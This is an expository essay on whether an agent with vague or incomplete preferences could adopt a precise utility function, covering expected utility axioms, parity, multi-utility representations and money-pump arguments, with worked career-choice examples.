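# Formal utility functions and vague preferences: can an agent prefer a formalisation to its own values?

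## The question, and what a decision theory needs from a utility function

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything able to deliberate and act, ought to choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The orthodox answer is expected utility theory. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each option, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the largest total. Real agents seldom have such numbers. They have vague preferences, which leave some comparisons unsettled, make others imprecise and sometimes contradict one another. A formalisation is a fully specified utility function that someone offers an agent as a guide in place of its vague preferences. The question is whether someone could write a formalisation that works in actual decisions and that the agent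 would, on reflection, rather follow than its own preferences.

Suppose a woman can either train as a doctor or try to make a living as a cellist. She gives herself an 80% chance of finishing the training and getting a hospital post, and otherwise she drops out. She gives herself a 30% chance of a seat in an orchestra, and otherwise she will teach the cello privately. To compare the careers, she sets dropping out at 0 and the hospital post at 100, so medicine scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. If she can bring herself to place teaching about halfway between those outcomes, at 50, the cello scores 0.3 × u + 0.7 × 50, where u is the utility of the orchestra seat. The two careers score the same when u is 150, so she should play if u is higher and study medicine if it is lower. For example, the cello scores 71 if u is 120 and 95 if u is 200.

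She has no idea whether u is 120 or 200. She cares about being useful to sick people and about music, but she has no rate for trading one against the other, so she cannot complete the calculation. Better estimates of her chances would move the threshold, but she still would not know which side of it u is on.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The modern way to find the missing number is to derive utilities from preferences. An agent's preference relation, written A ≼ B, holds when the agent ranks option B at least as high as option A. If A ≼ B and B ≼ A both hold, the agent is indifferent between them; if only A ≼ B holds, the agent prefers B. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, so each of the two careers, as the cellist sees them, is a lottery. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent prefers the lottery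 with the higher expected number.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preference relations have a utility function behind them. Their answer, which Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson lay out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, consists of four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two options, A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both).
2. Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
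3. Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
4. Independence: for any option C and any probability p above zero, A ≼ B exactly when the agent ranks "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "A with probability p, otherwise C".

Continuity rules out any outcome so terrible that even a tiny chance of it is never worth taking for a modest gain. Many people feel they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, yet they will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Independence means that the choice between two lotteries should depend only on how they differ.

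The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ),

where lottery L yields outcome Oₖ with probability pₖ. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation: any other function that does the same job has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero. Temperature scales work the same way, and this is why the cellist was free to put 0 and 100 wherever she liked.

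The theorem's construction assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. Continuity guarantees that, for each outcome in between, the agent finds some gamble between the best and worst outcomes exactly as good. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence then lets the agent replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

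In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a holidaymaker ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4. Each utility on the second scale is four times the one on the first, plus one. Both scales also imply a preference the holidaymaker was never asked about. A coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff has utility 1/2 on the first scale and 3 on the second, so Bangkok ranks above it on both.

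The cellist can try the same method. She needs to find the chance of getting the orchestra seat, with dropping out of medicine as the alternative, that she considers exactly as good as a guaranteed hospital post. A chance of 5/6 would make the seat worth 120, 2/3 would make it worth the break-even value of 150, and 1/2 would make it worth 200. But every chance between 1/2 and 5/6 seems about equally defensible to her. The method replaces a question about music and medicine with one about gambles. She can't answer either, so her preferences violate completeness, as most people's do somewhere.

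### Agents who break the axioms

The theorem supplies a utility function only for agents who satisfy the axioms, and an agent can violate the axioms even with firm opinions on every pair of options. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case. One ticket will be drawn from a hundred, numbered 1 to 100. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second.

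No utility function fits that pair of preferences. Once we cancel what the two options in each choice share, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Further questioning would not help, since there is no hidden function to uncover.

How this bears on advice depends on what one takes utility to be. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, separates constructivists, who treat utility as just a convenient representation of preferences, from realists, who treat it as a psychological quantity such as strength of desire. For a constructivist, the instruction to maximise expected utility gives no guidance. An agent who satisfies the axioms already follows it by acting on its preferences, and an agent who violates them has no utility function to maximise. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision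 Theory*, raises the same difficulty, arguing that if a representation theorem presupposes perfectly rational preferences, it cannot justify advice that corrects them. Yet people do seem to give such advice. In Neth's example, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, given some chance of rain and a smaller chance of umbrella muggers. The expected utility is −1.5 for taking it and −1 for leaving it, so a decision theorist recommends leaving it, whatever the person was inclined to do beforehand. Neth's remedy is a new theorem that recovers an agent's probabilities even when many of its preferences are irrational. But the umbrella example stipulates its utilities, and the cellist's problem lies in the utilities themselves.

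Realism about utility helps only people who have intuitive access to how strongly they desire things, as Thoma notes. If utility is strength of desire, such people have utilities they can consult directly, even if they break every axiom. But the cellist has looked for a number and found none.

Constructivists usually replace the instruction with another, to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. Whether an agent has reason to obey is a separate question, but obeying would not by itself determine which career she should choose. She could assign the orchestra seat a utility of 120 or 200 and be coherent either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that there are many ways to be consistent. Surely not all of them amount to pursuing one's true ends.

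### Describing choices and stating values

If an agent satisfied all four axioms, its utility function would accurately summarise how it chooses, which is different from stating what it values. The difference is greatest on the view, popular among economists, that preferring something just means choosing it or being disposed to choose it. On that view, completeness is satisfied automatically, because the cellist will end up doing one thing or the other. If she enrols in medical school on the last day because the form was shorter, an economist who holds this view can record a preference for medicine, but that record could not have helped her decide the evening before.

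Philosophers mostly treat preferences as judgements that explain choices, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that motivates an agent, including cravings, terror and motives the agent would deny having. The notes give the example of a person in an abusive relationship whose partner has manipulated her into acts that hurt or degrade her. Her utility function, in this sense, gives great weight to pleasing him. It correctly describes what motivates her, but few people would say it describes what she should want.

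The numbers also don't measure how well an agent's life goes. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* firmly distinguishes "decision utility" from welfare. If someone keeps $100 rather than take a 10% chance of $1,000, then u($100) is greater than 0.1 × u($1,000) + 0.9 × u($0), but we can't infer how pleased the person is with $100. If two holidaymakers have the same preferences over Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff and all lotteries between them, the same utility function represents both, even if the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

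*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the common assumption that AI systems should match human preferences, makes a harsher complaint. It argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, and that utility functions neglect the possibility that some of those values are incommensurable (have no common measure). Both objections partly apply to the cellist. A ranking of her careers would omit the reasons for their order. It is less clear that this rules out a formalisation, since whoever writes one can consider those reasons when choosing the numbers. But a person who sees only the finished numbers has very little basis for deciding whether to accept them.

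### Three tests for a formalisation

A formalisation must be definite, meaning that it settles every comparison among the options it covers, if only by declaring a tie. A function that assigns 170 to the orchestra seat and numbers to the other options meets this requirement however the 170 was chosen, whereas "Music matters a great deal, and so do patients" does not.

It also has to be something the agent can reason with when a decision comes up. Thoma distinguishes a normative theory, which fixes what makes an action rational, from an action-guiding one, which helps somebody decide, and points out that a theory could be good at the first and bad at the second. Her example is whether to spend a year living on a boat. If there is an even chance that the boat is seaworthy, and the utilities are 200 for a good year afloat, 20 for a year with storm damage and 100 for staying at home, then living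 on the boat has an expected utility of 110, against 100 for staying at home. But she calls this decision table hopelessly underspecified, because it leaves out money and much else she cares about. A table that included everything would be too large for anyone to work through.

A utility function can be fully definite and still be unusable in practice. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good its author would judge that world "after an idealized process of reflection". If the process is well specified, every world has a definite utility. But the author admits to not knowing the function, and nobody could use it to make everyday decisions. The essay proposes that a powerful AI act on it instead, which leaves the task of using the function to another agent.

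The remaining test is endorsement, meaning that the agent judges, after reflection, that the formalisation should guide its choices. The first formalisation in the subject's history failed this test. When Pascal and Fermat discussed gambling in 1654, the quantity whose expectation mattered was money, which is definite and usable. Nicolas Bernoulli then described a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads, with a prize of $2 for heads on the first toss that doubles with every tails. Each possible length of the game adds a dollar to the expected winnings (2 × 1/2, then 4 × 1/4, and so on), so the total is infinite. Even knowing this, most people would pay only a small sum to play. They reject expected money as a guide to their choices, which is partly why Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer replaced money with utility.

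### What it would mean to care about the formalisation more

Another way to ask the question is whether an agent could care more about a formalisation than about its own preferences. This wording has at least three readings, and an argument for one may not support the others.

An agent might adopt the function as a tool. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a company's board that wants to promote shareholder value and evaluates its options with a utility function derived from that goal. The function need not match any individual director's desires. The directors can follow it in meetings without changing what they want, and they can drop it when it stops serving them.

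Or the agent might accept the function as a clearer statement of what it wanted all along. The cellist reads a proposal that puts the orchestra seat at 170, works through what it implies for a dozen other choices, and decides that this is what she had been trying to say. From then on, if she has a hunch on a tired evening that conflicts with the function, she considers the hunch more likely to be wrong, because she regards the function as better evidence about her values than her passing preferences are.

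The remaining possibility is that she comes to value maximising the function for its own sake. A high number is then one more thing she wants, perhaps the main thing, and no longer a proxy for music or patients.

All three attitudes ordinarily lead to the same choices. The choices differ when the function gives its highest score to an option in which the agent, on reflection, can see nothing good. An agent who treats the function as a tool disregards its ranking. One who took it for a statement of her values has a discrepancy to investigate, and may correct either the function or herself. One who values the maximum for its own sake takes the option. She will also sincerely say that the function ought to guide her, so her endorsement is poor evidence that she had any reason to start valuing the maximum this way.

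## What vague preferences are and how mathematics can represent them

The cellist could not find a gamble that would determine the value of an orchestra seat. An agent can fail to rank two options for several reasons, and the reason affects what a formalisation could do for her.

She may be indifferent, in which case she ranks the careers as equal and completeness holds. She may be ignorant of her own preferences, so that one career is better by her own standards but she has not worked out which. The careers may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Or the comparison may be vague in the way that "bald" is vague, so that nothing settles whether "better" applies. If she is ignorant, there is a correct number for the orchestra seat, and whoever formalises her preferences should try to find it. If the careers are incomparable or the comparison is vague,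 no such number exists, and writing one down adds something to her preferences.

### The small-improvement test

When an agent ranks option A neither above nor below option B, indifference is the easiest explanation to rule out. Suppose a slight improvement to A produces A+, which she prefers to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would have to prefer A+ to B, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. So if she does not prefer A+ to B, she was not indifferent.

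In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang traces the test to a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa and applies it to a career in corporate law and a career in philosophy. She asks us to fill in the details so that neither career seems better, and then to add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The legal career has improved, but it does not seem to follow that it is now better than the one in philosophy. The cellist would probably react the same way to a slightly better paid hospital post.

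Indifference would commit an agent to precise trade-offs. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) imagines someone supposedly indifferent between a small flat close to nature and a medium-sized one with a shorter commute. The medium-sized flat's building has flats of many sizes, and the largest is clearly preferable to the small flat near nature. Expected utility theory then requires an exact size at which a flat in that building becomes preferable. Few people could name that size, and Thoma doubts that their attitudes always determine one.

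The test does not rule out that the agent preferred philosophy all along and hesitated over the $1,000 only because she hadn't noticed. Chang replies with a case in which such ignorance is hard to believe. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You have all the relevant information, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so a sceptic would have to claim that you cannot know which of two drinks you like more.

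This works for drinks, but nobody has the same authority over which career would be better for them, and Chang grants that a sceptic could accept the point about tea but reject it for careers. So she also gives an abstract argument. Assume that one dollar of salary can never turn a legal career from worse than the philosophical one into better than it. Law is worse at a low enough salary and better at a high enough one, so at some salary in between it must be neither, or else a single dollar would have made the switch. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and a one-dollar difference would again turn worse into better. So none of the three usual relations holds at that salary.

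The weak point is the assumption about the dollar. It resembles the assumption that losing one hair never makes a man bald, which leads to absurdity when we apply it a hundred thousand times. Chang's argument applies its premise only once, but the premise may still seem true only because "better" is vague. In a later essay, Chang accepts that the small-improvement test alone is consistent with vagueness.

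An agent may also be ignorant in a way that thinking cannot fix. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a graduate who is deciding whether to enter medical school and cannot precisely evaluate how attractive life as a physician would be. She lacks experience, and Weirich argues that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited time for reflection could not make up for that. A year in a hospital might give her a more precise attitude, but that attitude would be new, and it would be odd to say that she had held it all along without knowing.

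### Parity and vagueness

John Broome, in the essay *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), defends the view that cases where the agent is neither indifferent nor ignorant are vague. As the legal salary rises dollar by dollar, philosophy is better at the bottom and law at the top, with a zone between them where neither seems better. The zone surely has blurred edges, since no exact salary is the first at which law is better. Near the upper edge, it is unclear whether law is better but plainly false that philosophy is. Broome argues that in such a lopsided case law is better. But then the zone cannot have both a blurred edge and an interior where "law is better" and "philosophy is better" are both plainly false. He keeps the blurred edges and concludes that every case in the zone is borderline. Most of the argument rests on the principle about lopsided cases, to which other philosophers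 have offered counterexamples.

Chang holds instead that some of these pairs stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Suppose that Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and that the two are not equally creative. Suppose also that a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, runs from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is obviously more creative. Chang assumes that a small difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart is therefore comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some other relation must.

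Chang admits that the premise fails where a rule settles comparisons without weighing one consideration against another. Suppose a rule counts one state of affairs as better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If two people have well-being (10, 9) in one state and (9, 10) in the other, the states are incomparable. Raising the first person's well-being by one point in the second state turns it into (10, 10), which is better than the first state.

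Her chain of sculptors also looks like the argument about hairs, so a defender of Broome can say that it is vague where comparability begins. Chang replies that comparability, unlike baldness, doesn't seem to come in degrees, though she is not sure that this is decisive. She also replies that if we decide to count a man with thinning hair as bald, nothing of substance remains to ask, whereas deciding to count law as better than philosophy leaves open the substantive question of how the two compare. Hard choices do feel this way, but the question might feel open only because far more depends on it than on who counts as bald.

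The dispute matters less for formalisation than one might expect. Whether the cellist's careers are on a par or the comparison is vague, her preferences do not rank them, so a utility function that ranks them adds something to her preferences. The writer of a formalisation could discover a ranking only if one already existed and she did not know it.

### Representing an agent by a set of utility functions

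For the cellist, the utility of the orchestra seat could be anything from 120 to 200. The obvious way to represent her preferences is with a set of utility functions, one for each number in that range, that differ only on the seat. Medicine scores 80 on all of them, while the cello's score runs from 71 to 95. If we say that she prefers one option to another only when every function scores it higher, the two careers are unranked.

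The set of functions still determines many of her preferences. If she were certain of getting the hospital post, medicine would score 100 on every function, while the cello scores at most 95. She therefore prefers a guaranteed hospital post to her chances in music, whatever the seat is worth within the range.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) gives the general definition. A non-empty set of functions is a multi-representation when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every function u in the set. The agent strictly prefers X if X also scores higher than Y on at least one function. This works like the rule about well-being, with utility functions in place of people, so Chang's premise about small differences fails here too. A small improvement to X can be just enough for it to score at least as high as Y on the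 last function where it had scored lower. The representation also cannot distinguish two options that are on a par from two that are incomparable, since it records both pairs as unranked. Chang objects that partial orderings of this kind describe too few of the attitudes a rational agent can have.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume an agent can compare every pair of alternatives. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had envisaged something similar but did not develop it. Aumann (1964), in a correction under the same title, reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

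The result that most later work builds on comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which appeared in a journal in 2004. It concerns lotteries over outcomes that form a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes qualifies, and so do all sums of money from nothing to a million dollars, but not all sums without limit. An agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

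L ≼ M exactly when EUᵤ(L) ≤ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ(L) is the expected utility of lottery L according to u. When U contains a single function, this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem again.

The remaining axioms are transitivity, independence, the trivial requirement that each option is at least as good as itself, and a version of continuity. The usual version requires an exact point of indifference, which the cellist lacks. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) instead uses a condition on limits. If two sequences of lotteries each approach a limit, and the agent ranks every lottery in the first sequence at least as high as its counterpart in the second, then she ranks the first limit at least as high as the second.

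Nau's proof, which covers finite lists of outcomes and states of the world, also shows why a set of functions appears. Moving from lottery L to lottery M adds probability to some outcomes and takes it from others. By independence, whether the agent ranks M at least as high as L depends only on this change. If she accepts two changes, she also accepts any mixture of them, so the acceptable changes form a convex cone, a region that spreads out from a point and has no dents. Each utility function corresponds to a flat plane through that point, with the changes that raise expected utility on one side. If her preferences are complete, the cone fills one whole side of a single plane, so one function is enough. Incomplete preferences give a narrower cone, which takes several planes, sometimes infinitely many, to bound. When a change raises expected utility under some of these functions and lowers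 it under others, the agent does not rank the two lotteries.

Dubra and colleagues show that the set representing given preferences is unique, except for differences that don't affect what its functions agree on. For example, if two functions both give M at least as high a score as L, so does any weighted average of them, so adding the average to the set doesn't change the preferences it represents. The cellist's whole range therefore reduces to its two ends, 120 and 200.

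Later work removed some of the restrictions. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) covers any set of outcomes, provided that each lottery has only finitely many. Nau also allows for imprecise beliefs. The cellist's 30% chance of an orchestra seat was presumably a guess, and a more careful representation would pair various probabilities with various utilities.

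The theorem leaves open what the functions in the set represent. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) suggests that a set of utilities can express an agent's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she has not had time to think them through. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) describes a decision maker who may just not know which option to prefer. An analyst can also use a set to record their own ignorance about a client whose preferences are complete. For someone who agrees with Broome, each function is one admissible way of sharpening a vague comparison. The same set can therefore represent an agent for whom one of its functions is correct or an agent for whom none is.

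The representation has limits even as a description. It requires transitivity, which vague desires can violate. Thoma describes a long row of flats, running from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, where neighbouring flats differ by something like one door handle. Someone who only wants a tasteful flat may be indifferent between every pair of neighbours and still prefer the last flat to the first. No set of utility functions can represent her preferences, or any preferences that form a cycle. The set also has a sharp boundary. A range from 120 to 200 includes 120 and excludes 119, but the cellist would be no more confident in that cutoff than in a single number.

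### Filling the gaps: a worked example

Two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, can reproduce the pattern in the small-improvement test. Suppose they represent someone who faces Chang's choice. Option A is the legal career, A+ is the same career with a slightly higher salary, and B is the career in philosophy. A scores 10 on u₁ and 4 on u₂, A+ scores 11 and 5, and B scores 5 and 8. A+ scores higher than A on both functions, so the agent prefers A+ to A. Both A and A+ score higher than B on u₁ but lower on u₂, so the agent ranks neither of them against B.

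A completion is a complete preference relation that keeps every comparison the agent has settled and fills in the rest. We can build one by giving u₁ a weight w between 0 and 1, giving u₂ the remaining weight, and adding. The scores are then

A: 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w

A+: 11w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 6w

B: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w.

A beats B when 4 + 6w is greater than 8 − 3w, which means that w is greater than 4/9. A+ beats B when w is greater than 1/3. Three values of w give three different orders:

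| Option | u₁ | u₂ | w = 0.3 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7 |
| A+ | 11 | 5 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 6.5 |

Every completion keeps A+ above A, the only preference the agent had settled among these options. Philosophy ranks highest at 0.3, and law ranks above it at 0.5 with or without the rise. At 0.4 law ranks above philosophy only with the rise, although the agent denied that the rise could make the difference. Anyone who turns her preferences into a single utility function of this kind has to contradict her about some small improvement, because on a single scale law always becomes as good as philosophy at some salary.

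The agent's preferences don't determine a value of w. Equal weights are not a neutral choice, because the scale of each function is arbitrary. If we multiply u₂ by ten, A scores (10, 40) and B scores (5, 80), but the agent's preferences are unchanged. Equal weights now give A 25 and B 42.5, so philosophy wins, whereas law won before. The threshold for w has moved from 4/9 to 8/9. Calling equal weights fair would require a way to compare a unit of u₁ with a unit of u₂, which the agent does not have.

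### Evidence from experiments

Most of the experimental evidence about incomplete preferences is indirect. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review it and describe a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues that elicited the same preference in two ways. One programme would completely clean up a polluted beach for $750,000 a year, and another would partly clean it up for $250,000. Some subjects chose between them. Others saw one programme in full and the other with a figure missing, and supplied the figure that would make the two equally good. Their answers imply a preference, since someone who says that the full clean-up would match the partial one at $500,000 must prefer the partial one when the full clean-up costs $750,000. Of the 104 subjects who chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up, but only 12% of the 170 who filled in a figure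 gave answers that favoured it.

The way options are described can have a similar effect. Blume and colleagues recount a 1982 experiment by McNeil and others, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of a hundred would survive. With surgery, 90 would be alive after the operation, 68 after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, the figures were 100 after treatment, 77 after a year and 22 after five years. Another group read the same outcomes stated as deaths. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

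Each study compared separate groups, so neither shows any individual's preference changing. But if the groups were alike, the beach study implies that at least 36% of people would favour the full clean-up when they choose and the partial one when they fill in a figure. The corresponding minimum for the cancer study is 26%.

Whether this amounts to incompleteness depends on what counts as a preference. Cailloux and Destercke count an attraction as a preference only if it remains stable over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in presentation. By that standard, many of these people had no preference between the options. If preferring is just choosing, they had a complete preference each time, and the preferences conflicted. So the experiments are good evidence that people's preferences are vague in the broad sense, which includes inconsistency, and weaker evidence that they are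 incomplete. A design that Cailloux and Destercke attribute to Danan and Ziegelmeyer is closer to the cellist's situation. It counts two options as unranked when someone will pay a small price to put off the decision, which an indifferent person would have no reason to do.

### Measuring the welfare of people with vague preferences

Many economists who evaluate policies want to measure welfare by people's own preferences, to avoid imposing somebody else's idea of what is good for them. When a person's preferences conflict, the dominant approach is "preference purification". The economist works out which consistent preferences the person would have if she were rational, and treats her departures from them as mistakes.

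Thoma argues that this rests on what she calls the precision fallacy. Even if expected utility theory is correct and people ought to have precise preferences, which she grants for the sake of argument, it doesn't follow that each person ought to have a particular set of them. She describes a tenant who picks a small, tasteful flat near work after an annoying commute, and a large, tacky one near the countryside when the estate agent's office has beautiful pictures of nature on the walls. The theory requires the tenant to settle on one ranking. If neither the theory nor the tenant's existing desires determine which, an economist has no basis for saying that the tenant "really" prefers the small flat. Thoma treats many violations of the independence axiom in the same way. Someone with Allais's pattern of preferences can become consistent by taking fewer risks or by taking more, and there may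 be no psychological fact about which option better reflects her attitude to risk.

The economist then has to fill the gap with something else, which Thoma suspects is often the economist's own values. People who discuss nudging tend to presume that consumers really prefer the healthier snack, and some formal methods for correcting choices under risk impose risk neutrality on everyone. She says there may be good reasons for both, but neither still defers to what people want. In the worked example, an adviser would be doing something similar if they set w at 0.5 and presented the result as the client's own ranking of law and philosophy.

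Thoma presents the claim that there is often no fact of the matter as a hypothesis, and she does not measure how often this is so. The argument would fail for a person who simply does not know her own preferences, since purification could then be a way to discover them. But the small-improvement test gives some reason to think that not everyone who hesitates is ignorant of their preferences, and if a fair number of people are like Thoma's tenant, a precise measure will misdescribe them.

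The person could make her own preferences precise, but Thoma thinks whether this helps depends on how she does it. If she refines her underlying desires, her interests become precise too. If she arbitrarily picks a ranking to get on with her life, and her desires remain as vague as before, her welfare can stay indeterminate. The cellist could adopt 170 for the orchestra seat as a tool in this way, but it would be no truer of her than 140.

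For economists who want to keep deferring to people, Thoma prefers a framework by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that leaves options unranked when people's choices between them vary without an identifiable mistake. The framework still yields recommendations where choices are stable, and economists have applied it to the default options in pension plans. A ranking with gaps can be useful to someone who evaluates policies, because they can decline to intervene when the options are unranked.

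The cellist can't decline in the same way, since she will either go to medical school or not. A set of utility functions represents her more faithfully than any single function, but it fails the test of definiteness, because medicine scores higher on some of the functions and the cello on others. A rule for choosing when the functions rank the options differently would settle the choice, and so would a value for w, but she would have to get either one from something other than her present preferences.

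## Whether an agent with vague preferences has reason to adopt a precise utility function

A precise utility function would rank the cellist's two careers, but it is not obvious why she should want one. Most people keep vague preferences all their lives. She has reason to replace hers only if she loses something by keeping them, and the best-known argument that she does involves an imagined person who trades with her.

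### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own ranking. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. He starts with a contract for the full professorship, and the dean charges him $20 for each swap to a post he prefers. After three swaps he has the same contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

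The professor's preferences run in a circle. Vague preferences need not do so, and the pump against them works differently. Take Chang's choice again, between law (A), slightly better-paid law (A+) and philosophy (B), where the agent ranks B against neither version of law. Suppose she holds an offer of A+ and knows that two swaps are coming:

1. Someone offers her B in exchange for A+. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she has no objection, and she accepts.
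2. The same person offers her A in exchange for B. She does not prefer B to A either, and she accepts again.

She now has the legal career without the rise. Her score has gone from 11 to 5 to 10 on u₁ and from 5 to 8 to 4 on u₂, so she has ended up one point lower on each. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, credits this pump to Chang.

An agent who was indifferent between A and B would be safe, because she would refuse the first swap. Gustafsson points out that relabelling all the indifferences of an agent with complete preferences as gaps would not make the agent easier to exploit. Only gaps that survive small changes to the options can make an agent exploitable, and the small-improvement test detects these gaps.

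But her preferences don't require her to accept either swap, and if she stops at B, the other party has merely exchanged one career for another. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit her. To show that vague preferences are irrational, he needs a pump in which her preferences, together with some principles of rational choice, require her to accept the loss.

### Gustafsson's four offers

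Gustafsson asks where the agent goes wrong if she accepts both swaps. He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He also assumes that, if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, a series of her choices is irrational only if at least one of those choices is. Moving from B to A can't be the mistake, because A+ is gone by then and only the options still open should matter. So the mistake was giving up A+. That was a mistake even if she stops at B, because whether it was one can't depend on what she does later. She should therefore keep what she has whenever giving it up could lead to something worse and could not lead to anything she prefers.

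A cautious agent keeps A+ and avoids the two-swap pump, but her caution exposes her to another pump. Let A− be the legal career on a salary slightly below A's, and B− the philosophical career on a salary slightly below B's. She still does not rank any version of law against either version of philosophy. She holds A+, and the exploiter makes her up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Where caution leads |
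|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | offer 2 | accept, since refusing could lead to A− |
| 2 | A− | offer 3 | either, since A− and B are unranked |
| 3 | B | offer 4 | accept, since refusing could lead to B− |
| 4 | B− | she keeps A+ | either, since A+ and B− are unranked |

She works this out by backward induction, predicting her later choices and using them to make her earlier ones. At offer 4 she might take B−. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get her anything she prefers to B, so she would accept B. That makes offer 2 a choice between A− and B, and she might take A−. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with A−, which is worse than A, or with B, which she does not prefer to A. So she accepts A, although refusing all four offers would have left her with A+.

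Gustafsson also assumes that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made worse by some small amount, so a suitable B− exists. He further assumes that rationality is not a matter of luck. If vague preferences would force an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, so replying that no recruiter behaves like this doesn't answer the argument.

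He does not require anyone to have an opinion on every pair of options in advance. On his account, a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add numbers it has never stored. The cellist still doesn't meet his requirement, because she has compared her careers and found no ranking.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley rejects the premise that only the options still open should matter. An agent can instead follow a policy of never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she prefers to it. In the two-swap pump, she may exchange A+ for B, but she then refuses A, because she has turned down A+ and prefers it to A. Refusing does not go against her preferences, since she never preferred A to B.

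The policy also protects her against the four offers. If she reaches offer 2, she has already turned down A, so she won't take A−. If she reaches offer 4, she has turned down B, so she won't take B−. Refusing offer 1 can now lead only to B or A+. A+ is better than A, and B isn't worse than A, so a cautious agent refuses offer 1.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from the end. Suppose she gave up X for a choice between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because it is worse than X, even though she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. She could therefore have foreseen that giving up X would lead only to something worse, and she would have kept X.

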